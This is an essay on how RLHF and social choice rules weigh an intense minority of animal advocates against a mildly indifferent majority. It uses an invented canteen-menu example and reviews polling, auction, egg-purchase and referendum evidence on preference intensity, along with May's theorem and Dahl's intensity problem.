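# Animal advocates, indifferent majorities and preference intensity in AI preference aggregation

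## What happens when a few people care a lot and most people barely care?

Preference aggregation is the combining of many people's preferences into one ranking or decision. Elections do this, and so do companies that train AI systems on human judgments, though the companies seldom use the term. They ask many people which of two answers is better, then use the responses to train a single model that serves everyone. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such procedures, offers many rules for combining preferences, and different rules can give different results for the same people. A long-standing problem is the intense minority, a small group that cares a great deal about a question on which most people lean slightly the other way. Animal welfare may well be such a question.

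Suppose a hundred people share one AI assistant, and one of them asks it to write the weekly menu for their workplace canteen. The assistant could give either of two responses. Response A takes animal welfare into account, for example by using fewer eggs from caged hens and more beans. Response B ignores animal welfare and lists the usual dishes. Ten of the people are animal advocates, and each prefers A by 8 units. The other ninety each prefer B by 0.5 units.

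A unit here is one unit of log-odds in the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about how the strength of a person's preference affects their choices. Someone who prefers a response by one unit will pick it about 73 times in 100, because people misread things, get tired and change their minds. Each of the ninety has a preference of only half a unit, so they would still pick the animal-friendly menu about 38 times in 100. An advocate, with a preference of 8 units, would pick the menu they like less about once in 3,000 tries. The case also assumes that a unit means the same thing for everybody, which is a large and contested assumption.

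Majority rule picks B because it counts only how many people prefer each option. Adding up everyone's utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for each person, favors A. Quadratic voting, in which people buy votes from a fixed budget and each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last, also picks A unless the budgets are tight. A Bradley-Terry reward model, the kind of scoring function AI developers commonly fit to human comparisons, scores B only slightly higher than A.

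The canteen and its numbers are invented, as is the closest published parallel, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses to introduce its subject. A company builds an assistant to help high school students with college admissions and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most of the customers come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback removes it from the answers. The majority gets a marginally better assistant, while poorer students lose advice they relied on to work out how to pay for college.

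### Preference, intensity and indifference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. The ranking doesn't show how strongly the person prefers it. That strength is called preference intensity, and we can measure it by the utility gap, the difference between the utilities the person attaches to the two options. For example, an advocate might have a gap of 8 and everyone else a gap of 0.5.

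Ordinal information gives only the order of the options. "Ten people prefer A and ninety prefer B" is ordinal, and majority rule needs nothing more. Cardinal information also gives the size of the gaps between options, which is needed to add up utilities. Much of the disagreement between the rules arises because some use only the order and others also use the gaps. Rules that use only the order count an animal advocate's strong preference the same as someone else's mild one.

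Whether a gap is zero or just small matters a great deal to the result. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates strict preference ("better") from indifference ("equal in value to"). The difference is easy to miss in conversation, because a person with no gap and a person with a gap of 0.5 will both tell you that they don't really mind.

Suppose the ninety are completely indifferent between A and B. Under majority rule they have no reason to vote, and if they abstain, the advocates win ten to nil. The sum of utilities also favors A, because only the advocates have a preference. Under quadratic voting, nobody spends credits on B. If a developer forces the ninety to choose anyway, they may as well choose at random, which gives A about 45 of their choices plus the advocates' ten, for a total of about 55. So the reward model also picks A.

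| Rule | The ninety lean towards B by 0.5 | The ninety are indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | B | A, if the indifferent abstain |
| Sum of utilities | A | A |
| Quadratic voting | A, unless budgets are tight | A |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | B, narrowly | A, narrowly |

If the majority is truly indifferent, the conflict disappears, and few people would object to the outcome. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) sets out the principle behind this, which economists call the strong Pareto principle: if at least one person prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x, then x is better for society, even if everyone else is indifferent. If the ninety lean towards B, however, the principle no longer applies, because somebody loses whichever option is chosen.

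How sudden the change is depends on how people with tiny leans behave. In the formal model that Siththaranjan and colleagues use, an indifferent rater counts as half a choice for each response, while a rater with any lean counts as a full choice for the favoured one. If the ninety go from exactly zero to a thousandth of a unit in B's favour, A's share of the comparisons falls from 55 in 100 to 10. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption the change is more gradual, because people who slightly prefer one response still often choose the other. This is the only reason B's win in the running case is narrow. Real raters presumably fall somewhere between the two models.

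It would help to know how many people are indifferent, but the usual feedback form hides this by asking for the better of two responses. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), raters could accept as many responses as they liked. Across 321 preference events, they most often accepted several, and keeping only the majority's winner discarded four out of every five acceptances that one of the responses had received. That is decent evidence that forced choices make people look more decided than they are. It does not show that those raters had no preference, since a person can find both menus acceptable and still prefer one.

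A worse confusion is possible when each person makes only one comparison. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, that a population in which nobody cares then looks exactly like one split evenly between people with strong opposite preferences. Each response wins half the time in both cases, so a developer looking at the records could not tell whether an office was indifferent to the menu or bitterly divided over it.

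BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what I do or get, from external preferences, which concern what other people do or get. Dworkin had people in mind, but the idea extends easily to animals. An advocate could eat the bean stew under either menu, but she wants hens not to live in cages, which is an external preference. The ninety mostly want the lunch they are used to, which is a personal preference, though some may also have the external preference that their colleagues be left alone to eat what they like. Dworkin made this distinction to argue that external preferences should not count when a society shares out goods. If that argument also applies to the canteen, the advocates' 8 units should be left out of the sum.

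### How human feedback trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments to shape a model's behaviour. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) described it as the leading AI companies' main strategy for making language models more capable, controllable and aligned with human values. RLHF starts with a model that has already learned to produce text by training on a very large body of writing.

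The developer has this model write responses to many prompts and shows them to human raters, usually in pairs, and a rater picks the better response in each pair. The canteen request might be one of many thousands of prompts, with the two menus shown side by side.

Next the developer fits a reward model to the choices. This second learned function gives every response a score, and the developer adjusts it until the differences between scores predict the raters' picks as well as possible. The fitted model can then score responses that no human has seen. This is necessary because the raters see only a small fraction of what the assistant will write, and they are themselves only a small sample of the people who will use it.

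During the reinforcement learning that follows, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it began. Halpern and colleagues note that when this penalty is weak, even a small difference in score can shift a large part of the model's output. In the canteen example, a narrow win for B in the reward model may therefore produce an assistant that almost never writes the animal-friendly menu, rather than one that writes it nearly half the time.

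Some developers ask raters to rank several responses or score them. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model does much of the judging, but the question of whose views count still arises when people choose the principles.

### Why one shared model makes this a collective choice

The standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as noisy readings of a single shared standard. Halpern and colleagues grant that this has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. If nine raters say that a summary is accurate and one says that it isn't, the one has probably misread it.

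The ten advocates understand the menu but disagree with their colleagues about what makes a good one, and more data will not resolve this. Fitting a single score to everyone's choices therefore settles a dispute rather than estimating a hidden truth, and it does so inside a training procedure where nobody has to state how the dispute is settled.

The rules disagree about the canteen because some of them use preference intensity and others don't. Kenneth Arrow's famous theorem in social choice theory, proved in 1951, doesn't explain the disagreement. It shows that when there are at least three options, no way of combining individual rankings into a social one can meet a short list of mild-looking conditions unless it makes one person a dictator. The canteen has only two options.

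*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should fit the model to each user instead of averaging across users, because majority voting and averaging both suppress minority views. This looks right for many matters. If one person likes short formal answers and another likes long chatty ones, there is no reason to make them compromise. A shared model also serves a user who is in the minority on several such points badly on all of them.

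Personalisation works much less well for the menu, because the canteen will cook one menu whoever's assistant wrote it. Even where each person could have her own, personalisation gives the advocates little of what they want, because their preference is external. The more a preference concerns the world outside the conversation, the less a private model can satisfy it. If an advocate's own assistant considers hens but ninety other assistants don't, she gains almost nothing, since she was going to order the beans anyway.

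### The animals give no feedback

The hens have more at stake in the canteen's menu than anyone who eats from it, but they don't fill in the forms. The poorer students in the Pell Grant story, by contrast, were outnumbered, but as customers they could at least click on the answer they needed.

Gabriel (2020) notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that social choice procedures seem unable to settle deeper questions of standing, measurement and aggregation. Standing concerns whose views or interests are included, and somebody has to decide this before any aggregation rule can be applied. Ordinary RLHF implicitly gives standing to the people who rate responses, so an animal's interests are included only if one of those people cares about them.

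Writers who treat AI training as collective choice have noticed the gap. Conitzer and colleagues say in a footnote that small children and non-human animals, whose preferences are hard to elicit, might need "dedicated others" to represent them. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder. They discuss the general public rather than animals, but two of their suggestions would fit the hens: advocacy organisations could speak for those who lack the expertise to speak for themselves, and different stakeholder groups could carry different weights. Another option is to assess animals directly. Faunalytics' *Bringing Animals Into AI Ethics*, a summary of academic work, mentions using experts on animal behaviour, or measurements such as heart rate and body temperature, to learn how an animal is feeling.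 Those measurements could show that a caged hen is distressed, but not how much her distress should count against a preference for cheap omelettes.

In the running case, the advocates represent the hens by default. Nobody appointed them, and each has one rater's influence. If all ten left the company, the caged hens would be just as badly off, but all four rules would pick B. That is an odd way for a hen's welfare to count, and a fair reason to doubt that any method of combining human preferences gives the full answer. Tse, Singer and colleagues (2025) reach roughly this conclusion in *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals*. They argue that proposals for aligning AI with human preferences largely disregard animals, and that developers should build in a basic level of concern for them because we ought to prevent harm to animals when doing so requires no significant sacrifice. That concern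 would not depend on how many raters were advocates.

Some evidence suggests that current systems lean towards something like response B. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* reports that models reliably recognise statements that devalue animals because of their species but often judge them morally acceptable, and that the bias is particularly strong against farmed animals. Nautilus' *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* reports that models readily supply recipes for the meat of any animal except cats and dogs. It also reports that GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, listed animal welfare or cruelty among the world's ten most pressing ethical issues in six out of ten answers, but never in the top three.

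The evidence is too limited to blame preference aggregation for all this. The research on speciesist bias names the text that models learn from and human-centred training as possible causes, but only as conjecture. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that animal welfare gets little attention in pretraining and especially little in the later stages, which use human feedback. So in many cases there may have been no contest between advocates and a mild majority, because no rater ever saw the two menus. Where raters do see them, the weight hens get in the result depends on how many people care about hens, how much those people care, and whether the aggregation rule includes strength of preference. The figures of 8 and 0.5 are assumed values for how much people care.

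## How strongly do animal advocates and other people care about animals?

The running case assumes that a small group cares a lot about animals and a large group cares a little about something else. But advocates might make up more or fewer than ten in a hundred people, and the majority might lean towards animals too, or have strong preferences of its own. The evidence comes from polls, auctions, egg sales and referendums. Most of it is American, and none of it is expressed in log-odds.

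### Counting the advocates

Vegetarians are the easiest group to count. The Packer's *Gallup* reports that in July 2023, 4% of Americans told the polling company Gallup they were vegetarian and 1% said they were vegan, and that these shares had changed little since 2012. The Vegetarian Resource Group (2025) puts vegetarians, including vegans, at 3 to 4% of American adults. Gallup lets respondents decide what the words mean. Its 2012 question was "do you consider yourself to be a vegetarian, or not?", and when Gallup (2012) asked about "vegan", 7% had no opinion, perhaps because they didn't know the word.

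Diet is only a rough guide to advocacy. Some vegetarians avoid meat for their health, and many people who eat chicken would sign a petition against cages. Polls about bans give much higher figures than polls about diet. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how societies extend moral concern to new groups, asked 1,094 American adults whether they agreed with statements such as "I support a ban on slaughterhouses". Among those with an opinion, 47% supported banning slaughterhouses, 49% factory farming and 33% all animal farming, according to Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*. Two repeats of the survey found 45% and 49% support for banning slaughterhouses.

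Of the same respondents, 97% agreed that eating meat is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to choose. It is hard to believe this and also want slaughterhouses closed after thinking about both for long, so the survey may not show that half of Americans side with advocates. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which may have raised agreement with both views. The Sentience Institute says that it avoided reversing many of the statements to prevent confusion, and that this might have been a mistake. Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026), which covers waves up to 2025, does list a reversed statement, "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses".

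Two economists, Norwood and Murray, thought the 2017 result outrageous and repeated the slaughterhouse question in 2018, but got much the same answer. When they then asked supporters whether they had known that they would not be able to eat meat without slaughterhouses, more than a quarter said no. Excluding those people cut support from 47% to 34%. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and funders, suspects that even more supporters were confused but were embarrassed to admit that they hadn't understood a statement they had just endorsed.

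Rethink Priorities then wrote a fuller question. Respondents read that some members of Congress wanted to make slaughterhouses illegal, then read a short argument from each side. In a first survey of 700 people, 20% of those who didn't have to explain their answer supported the ban, compared with 8% of those who did. In a second survey of 2,698 people, all of whom had to explain their answer, 16% supported the ban, 68% opposed it and the rest didn't know.

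The second survey is the better guide. The first has margins of error so wide (11 to 35% for one group, 4 to 14% for the other) that it can't really show whether giving reasons changes people's answers. The new wording also isn't neutral. The argument against the ban includes an assurance that existing practices are humane, while the argument for it depends on the claim that killing animals is wrong, which people who dislike slaughterhouses could reject. In a reply under the forum copy of *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, someone who worked on the 2017 survey adds that the answer scales differed and the samples presumably did too. Even so, support is probably shallow if it shrinks by two-thirds once people hear the other side.

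In surveys about how farms treat animals, large majorities side with the animals. Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* reports that 82 to 85% of respondents opposed battery cages, cramped barns, gestation crates (narrow stalls for pregnant sows) and the culling of chicks. Sentient Media cites a 2023 survey by the ASPCA, an animal protection charity, in which 75% favoured a ban on new factory farms. Faunalytics does research for animal advocates, but it gave its survey the bland title "Opinions on Farming Practices" to avoid attracting people with the strongest views.

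This fits poorly with the running case, where the ninety lean away from the animal-friendly option. On the treatment of hens alone, most people seem to lean the same way as the advocates. But people can disapprove of cages in a survey without giving anything up, so their answers don't show how much they would give up to get rid of them.

### An auction over hens that nobody would eat

In *Speciesism, altruism and the economics of animal welfare*, Lusk and Norwood (2011) used real money to measure how strongly people care about animals. They recruited people in Dallas, Chicago and Wilmington, North Carolina, for what they described as a study of food preferences, and paid each person $65 to $85. They got usable results from 288 people.

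Each participant learned about either egg farms or pig farms and then saw two systems: cages and an aviary with outdoor access for hens, or crates and pasture for pigs. The moderators never said which was better for the animals. Participants chose the farm they preferred and entered the most they would pay to move 1, 100 and 1,000 animals to it from the other farm. They would never eat the eggs or meat, so they had no reason to bid for better-tasting food.

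At the end of the session, the researchers randomly picked one participant and one of that person's three bids, then compared the bid with a random secret price. If the bid was higher, the participant paid the secret price and the animals were actually moved to the chosen farm. If it was lower, nothing happened. Because a bid affects whether you buy but not how much you pay, your best strategy is to bid exactly what the move is worth to you.

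| | 1,000 hens | 1,000 sows and their offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Average bid | $57.18 | $23.34 |
| Median bid | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Share who bid zero | 29% | 37% |
| Largest bid for the aviary or pasture | $3,719 | $1,000 |
| Largest bid for the cages or crates | $4.90 | $6.00 |
| Share who bid more than the average | 8% | 5% |
| Average without those people | $4.92 | $2.84 |

The auction bids closely fit a picture of a few people who care intensely about animals and many who barely care. In the hen auction, the typical participant would pay a fifth of a cent per hen. About ten of the 126 participants bid more than the average, and their bids make up roughly 92% of all the money bid. One bid of $3,719 makes up about half of the total. In the pig auction, the top 5% of bidders account for about 88% of the money.

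The few people who preferred the cages did so weakly. None would have paid even $5 to keep a thousand hens in them. The only sign of a strong preference for confinement was one person's answer, worth $3,788 in favour of crates, to a hypothetical question about every sow in the country.

The averages are unreliable. Lusk and Norwood multiply the hen figure by the adult population and estimate that moving a thousand hens is worth $12.7 billion to Americans, when the country's entire egg production was worth $7 billion. Using the median instead would give about $440 million. One bid accounts for half of the total, and the standard error of the average is about $35, so another 126 people could easily have produced a very different average.

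Some of the big bidders may also have wanted the researchers to report that people love hens. Each session had about 25 people, so any particular bid had roughly a one in 75 chance of counting, and someone could bid thousands of dollars and probably pay nothing. But the moderators repeatedly stressed that the winner would have to pay, and participants asked whether they could use credit cards. The bids also depend on how much money people have, so dollars are an imperfect common scale for how much they care.

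The smaller bids have a different problem, which is that the median rose only from 50 cents for one hen to $2 for a thousand. A person who cared about each hen separately would presumably pay far more for a thousand, so many of these bids look more like small payments to ease the bidder's conscience than valuations of the hens' welfare.

Egg buyers also differ widely in what they would pay for cage-free eggs, according to a survey of more than 2,000 of them in Lusk (2018), *Consumer Beliefs, Knowledge, and Willingness-to-Pay for Sustainability-Related Poultry Production Practices*. Choices' *Do Consumers Really Know What Cage-Free Is and What It Entails?* describes some consumers as willing to pay large premiums for animal welfare and others as unwilling to pay any. Norwood told Sentient Media that, in his view, the vast majority "really don't care about farm animals that much".

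### Why do people ban the eggs they buy?

In 2008, 63% of California's voters chose to ban small cages for laying hens. According to Lusk, in *Why don't people vote like they shop?*, 90 to 95% of the eggs Californians bought at the time came from such cages. Supermarket scanner data reported by NC State (2022) put the cage-free share a little higher, at 14% of consumption. On either estimate, millions of people must have voted to ban the kind of eggs they bought, a pattern economists call the vote-buy gap.

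The gap between votes and purchases might exist only because voters and shoppers are different people. A vegan, for example, can vote on eggs without buying them. *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) tested this by having the same people do both. Participants first chose between a cookie made with caged eggs, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, and nothing. They then voted in groups on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie, and if the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

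*Why don't we vote like we shop?*, by Lusk, reports that about 80% of the people who had picked the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it, so the gap between shopping and voting exists within individuals. It is harder to settle how much they care, and there are at least three ways to interpret the gap.

The simplest explanation is that most people prefer uncaged hens, but not enough to pay the higher price. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite an estimate that cage-free white eggs cost about $1 more per dozen, a premium of 56%. Californians eat about 300 eggs a year each, so going cage-free would cost a typical person about $25 a year. On this reading, people who won't pay that don't mind the cages very much, and their shopping is a better measure of how much they care than their votes, which exaggerate it. They may have voted for the ban because it felt good, or because they assumed that farmers would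 bear the cost.

Another possible explanation is free-riding, where people want something but leave others to pay for it. One hen lays roughly 300 eggs a year, so a shopper who switches to cage-free eggs pays $25 to keep about one hen out of a cage. A ban would cost a voter the same $25 but free millions of hens, because everyone else would have to switch too. Someone can therefore consistently vote for the ban without switching on their own. If people are doing this, their shopping badly understates how much they care.

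Free-riding surely explains some of the gap, but Lusk and Norwood's auction casts doubt on whether it explains all of it. They also asked participants, hypothetically, what they would pay to move every laying hen in the United States, and the median answer was $2.25. That is far less than $25 a year, even though the question covered all the hens and participants didn't actually have to pay.

The cookie experiment included a weak test of free-riding. If people vote for bans because a ban helps more animals than one purchase does, the gap between voting and buying should be wider in bigger groups. Paul and colleagues compared groups of about five with groups of about fifty and found the opposite. But fifty cookies don't contain many eggs, so even the big groups had almost no effect on hens. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that people vote for bans only because one vote never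 matters, since one vote often decides the outcome in a group of five.

The remaining explanation is that people want different things in the two settings. As citizens they consider what the rules should be, and as shoppers they consider what they feel like eating. Paul and colleagues fall back on this explanation after their others fail to account for the gap, which is weak support for it. If it's correct, though, there may be no single number for how much a person cares about hens. An AI developer's wording would then matter, since raters would probably answer "Which menu would you rather have?" as shoppers and "Which menu should the assistant suggest?" more like citizens.

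Ignorance also explains part of the gap, since some shoppers may think they already buy cage-free eggs. But much of the gap remained when the experimenters labelled the cookies clearly, with the share voting for the ban still exceeding the share buying cage-free by 15 to 20 percentage points. Outside the laboratory, *The effect of proposition 2 on the demand for eggs in California* (Lusk, 2010) found that demand for cage-free and organic eggs in San Francisco and Oakland rose in the months before the 2008 vote and in response to articles about it.

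After the ban left only the more expensive cookies, between 22% and 43% of those who had previously bought a cookie bought nothing, depending on the version of the experiment. This is the clearest sign that the voters hadn't weighed the cost. Lusk points out that egg producers fear exactly this kind of drop in sales.

### What can a yes-or-no vote show?

Californians were not unusual in voting for better conditions. When proposals went further, voters turned them down.

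| Vote | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | Ban small cages for hens, and similar confinement of pigs and calves | 63% yes |
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Ban close confinement and the sale of eggs, pork and veal produced with it | 78% yes |
| California, 2018 | Set stricter space rules, including for products from other states | 63% yes |
| Switzerland, 2022 | End intensive livestock farming and hold imports to the same standard | 63% no |
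| Sioux Falls, 2022 | Ban new slaughterhouses inside the city | 52% no |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses inside the city | 64% no |
| Sonoma County, 2024 | Phase out large livestock farms in the county | 85% no |

Results like these give only ordinal information. California's 63% yes vote would be the same whether every yes voter had a utility gap of 0.5 or 8. The 37% who voted no might likewise have included both egg farmers facing ruin and people who dislike ballot measures in general.

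We can learn slightly more by comparing votes. California passed its cage ban easily, but one of its counties rejected limits on large farms by more than five to one. That would make sense if many people who voted for the cage ban cared only a little about animals and changed sides when the farm limits threatened something they valued.

Voters who opposed these measures may have valued something other than meat. Denver's measure would have closed a single lamb plant and Sonoma's would have hit local dairy and poultry farms, but shoppers in both places could have kept buying whatever they liked. Much of the opposition was about jobs and farming families. The 48% who voted yes in Sioux Falls can't all have been animal advocates, and that vote is even harder to interpret because Rethink Priorities quotes a comment that the group behind the measure didn't want a slaughterhouse nearby but had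 no objection to one outside the city.

Switzerland's vote is the most informative of the four defeats because the proposal concerned welfare standards, which were popular in California and Massachusetts. The Swiss proposal covered all farm animals and would have required conditions at least as good as those on organic farms, so it could have raised the prices of meat, milk and eggs. Voters seem more willing to support welfare standards when the standards cost little.

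### How much do people mind losing meat?

People who barely care about hens may still care a good deal about what they eat. McFadden, Ferraro and Messer (2022), in *Private costs of carbon emissions abatement by limiting beef consumption*, used a reverse auction to find the smallest payment people would accept to stop eating beef. The 626 participants, who all ate beef and owned a car, gave separate answers for periods from one week to one year. Whoever asked for the least would win and receive the second-lowest amount, so nobody could gain by asking for more than they needed. Winners had to provide urine samples to prove that they had stopped eating beef.

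About half of the participants would give up beef for a week for $5 or less, for a month for $25 or less, and for a year for $300 or less. For the year, participants wanted about $177 more for each step up the study's scale of beef consumption, and about $367 less for each step up a scale of willingness to eat less meat for the climate.

Three hundred dollars is 150 times the $2 that the median participant in the hen auction would pay to move a thousand birds. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, since people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to acquire it, and a year of meals is a bigger commitment than a one-off donation. But participants in the beef auction could still eat chicken and pork. Most people would presumably demand more to give up all meat, though McFadden and colleagues didn't ask.

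The sample was fairly young and came from a public event and a shop at a large university. Only the lowest offer could win, so someone who would have wanted $2,000 had little reason to work out the exact figure. The median is therefore more reliable than the highest offers.

Substitutes don't remove the problem. In a Swedish survey described in the University of Gothenburg's *Lower prices can make more people eat vegetarian*, about two in three people wouldn't consider switching to a vegetarian burger even if it cost less than two-thirds as much as the meat one. Taste was the most common reason for choosing meat, and 30 to 40% of respondents didn't know what the substitutes were like.

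The size of the loss depends on how long the restriction lasts. Five dollars a week is about 70 cents a day, so going without beef for one lunch is a small loss for at least half of these people, while going without it for a year is a serious one. People might also resent a rule more than a voluntary deal for cash. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 97% said that eating meat is a personal choice, which suggests that they would. The auction can't measure that resentment, because everyone in it could avoid the restriction by naming a price too high to win.

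### What this means for the 8 and the 0.5

The majority's 0.5 is plausible for some questions and much too low for others. If an assistant adds a sentence about caged hens to a recipe, an uninterested reader loses a few seconds. If it replaces some of the eggs on one week's menu with beans, most people get a slightly less familiar lunch. Half a unit seems reasonable for either. If the canteen stopped serving meat for good, the beef auction suggests that many of the ninety would mind much more than that.

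In the polls and the hen auction, most people who had a view preferred better treatment for animals, provided it cost them nothing. So if the ninety prefer response B, it is probably because their attachment to the usual dishes slightly outweighs their mild goodwill towards hens. A majority might well prefer a menu with the same dishes, made with eggs from better-treated hens, at the same price.

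Intense advocates clearly exist, but ten in a hundred may be an overestimate. Only about 4% of Americans are vegetarian, and the people who bid above the average made up 5% of the pig auction and 8% of the hen auction. The share matters because, with the gaps fixed at 8 and 0.5, the sum of utilities favours A only if at least six of the hundred people are advocates. With four, the advocates contribute 32 units and everyone else contributes 48, so B wins.

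The advocates may also care more, relative to everyone else, than the case supposes. The case gives them a gap of 8, which is 16 times everyone else's gap of 0.5. In the hen auction, the top ten bidders offered about $660 each on average, more than 100 times the average of about $5 among the rest. Those dollars can't be converted into log-odds, and one enormous bid accounts for much of the difference, so the auction doesn't show that the advocates' gap should be 60 instead of 8. It does suggest that a large ratio isn't far-fetched.

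None of this evidence is precise enough to replace the invented figures with estimates. With ten advocates, the sum switches from A to B once the other ninety people prefer B by more than about 0.89 units each. At that point, each of them would pick the animal-friendly menu 29 times in 100 instead of 38, a difference far too small for these polls, auctions and votes to detect.

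## What does majority rule do, and why might intensity be ignored?

Majority rule doesn't require estimates of preference intensity, which remain very uncertain whether they come from polls, auctions or votes. In the running case, response B beats response A by 90 votes to 10. The ten advocates lose 80 units in total and the other ninety people gain 45 in total, so the group is 35 units worse off than under A.

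A bigger gap on the advocates' side would make this loss worse without changing the result. If they preferred A by 80 units each, or 8,000, they would still have only ten votes, and A would need 41 of the other ninety to switch. Some might switch by mistake. If people vote for the wrong menu as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, A gets about 44 votes on average and wins outright roughly 8 times in 100. But nearly all of these mistakes are on the majority's side. An advocate with a gap of 8 already votes for A almost every time, so caring more can't add a vote.

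### Where May's theorem leaves intensity out

The best-known mathematical argument for majority rule is a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. For a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets these conditions:

- Each person reports only that they prefer A, prefer B or are indifferent.
- The result doesn't depend on who cast which vote (anonymity).
- The rule treats the two options alike, so swapping their names swaps the result (neutrality).
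- If A is winning or tied and one person shifts towards A, then A wins (positive responsiveness).

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes for each option matters. If the numbers are equal, neutrality forces a tie, because a rule that picked A would have to pick B once the options' names were swapped, even though the numbers hadn't changed. Positive responsiveness then means that an option with one more vote than the other wins, and that it still wins if it gains further votes.

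Adding up utilities takes intensity into account and still meets the last three of May's conditions. The total stays the same if people trade utility gaps, swapping the names of the menus swaps the result, and a person who shifts towards A always helps A. The sum fails only the first condition, which restricts what people can report. So May's theorem doesn't show that a fair rule has to ignore intensity. It supports majority rule once we have decided to use only ordinal information, but it gives no reason for that decision.

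The theorem does rule out some cruder ways of helping the advocates. Giving them extra votes because they are advocates would break anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority for any menu that ignores animals would break neutrality (and wouldn't help them here, since B has 90% of the votes).

### The intensity problem

Political scientists have worried for decades about the information that majority rule leaves out. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl considered what should happen when a minority cares far more than the majority opposing it. Hill notes in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (2022) that Dahl traced the American Civil War to intense preferences about the western lands.

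Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, quote Dahl as writing that probably no one would advocate majority rule for every situation. He also seems to have doubted that a better rule would help. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of old student notes whose host doesn't vouch for them, quotes his conclusion that "no solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules". According to the notes, Dahl considered whether judicial review or the US Senate could protect an intense minority from an apathetic majority, and decided that neither could. Because every state has the same number of Senate seats, the Senate gives extra representation to people in small states, whether or not they care about the question.

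Kendall and Carey give the example of two couples, the Joneses and the Smiths, who have finished dinner and are deciding whether to play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music on the radio or sit and chat. Three of them don't much care. Mr Smith is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon while working, and very strongly wants to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey report that some theorists think Mr Smith should clearly have his way, because that is fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel.

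Using the preference gaps from the running case, Mr Smith's preference would count for 8 units, against at most 1.5 for the other three combined. But he is easier to indulge than the ten advocates. His friends can see that he's tired, so they don't need a theory of how to measure his feelings. The other three may also each want something different, in which case there is no majority against him, whereas the ninety all lean towards the same menu.

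Kendall and Carey reject the view that intense preferences should win just because they are intense. They are more concerned with stability and cooperation, since people who lose on something they care about deeply may stop cooperating with those who outvoted them. This matters for a country, but it gives the advocates little help, because ten annoyed colleagues are unlikely to stop an office from functioning. Yielding to minorities because they could cause trouble would also benefit people who can cause it rather than hens, which can't.

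### The case for counting heads

One reason to ignore intensity is that equal votes give people equal standing. Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl* (2019) quotes a later book in which Dahl wrote that majority rule is justified only as a means to political equality. On this view, the ninety are entitled to an equal say about lunch even if they don't care much about it, and nobody has to prove that they care enough to vote. A utilitarian would reply that equality means giving equal weight to equal interests, which leads back to adding up the gaps.

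*Five to Four*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal* about why courts decide by bare majority, distinguishes two possible justifications for majority decisions. They might be right more often, or they might just be a fair procedure. The first doesn't apply to the canteen menu, because the advocates aren't making a mistake, so majority rule there has to be justified as fair.

Ignoring intensity also avoids having to measure it, or to assume that a unit of intensity means the same thing for everybody. Kendall and Carey thought it highly doubtful that survey questions asking whether people agree "strongly" or "mildly" measure intensity in a politically meaningful way. Voting requires only a preference for one menu over another, which everybody understands.

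Another advantage of majority rule is that it doesn't reward people for feeling strongly or claiming to. With two options, nobody can do better than to vote for the one they prefer. If the reported strength of preferences counted, each of the ninety could claim to prefer the usual dishes by 0.9 units instead of 0.5, and together they would outweigh the advocates. Rewarding passion may also give people a reason to become more passionate over time, which might make lunch at the office less pleasant.

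The most hopeful argument is that wins and losses even out over time. You lose the vote on the menu but win the votes on parking and office temperature, so over the years everybody does about equally well.

Suppose the office votes on ten questions. On each one, a different ten people care by 8 units and lose to ninety who care by 0.5. Everyone loses once and wins nine times, so the losses even out. But each person gets only 4.5 units from the nine wins, and would have got 8 under a rule that let the intense minority win every time. Evening out the losses makes majority rule fair between people, but it doesn't make it good for them unless the people who care most about a question are also on the winning side about as often as everyone else.

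Now suppose that the same ten people lose every time. An advocate would need 16 mild wins on other questions to make up for one lost menu, or 832 a year if the canteen has a new menu each week. Even then she would only break even, while her colleagues would have won on the parking, the temperature and the menu. The hens could not make up their loss this way, because the menu is the only one of these questions that affects them.

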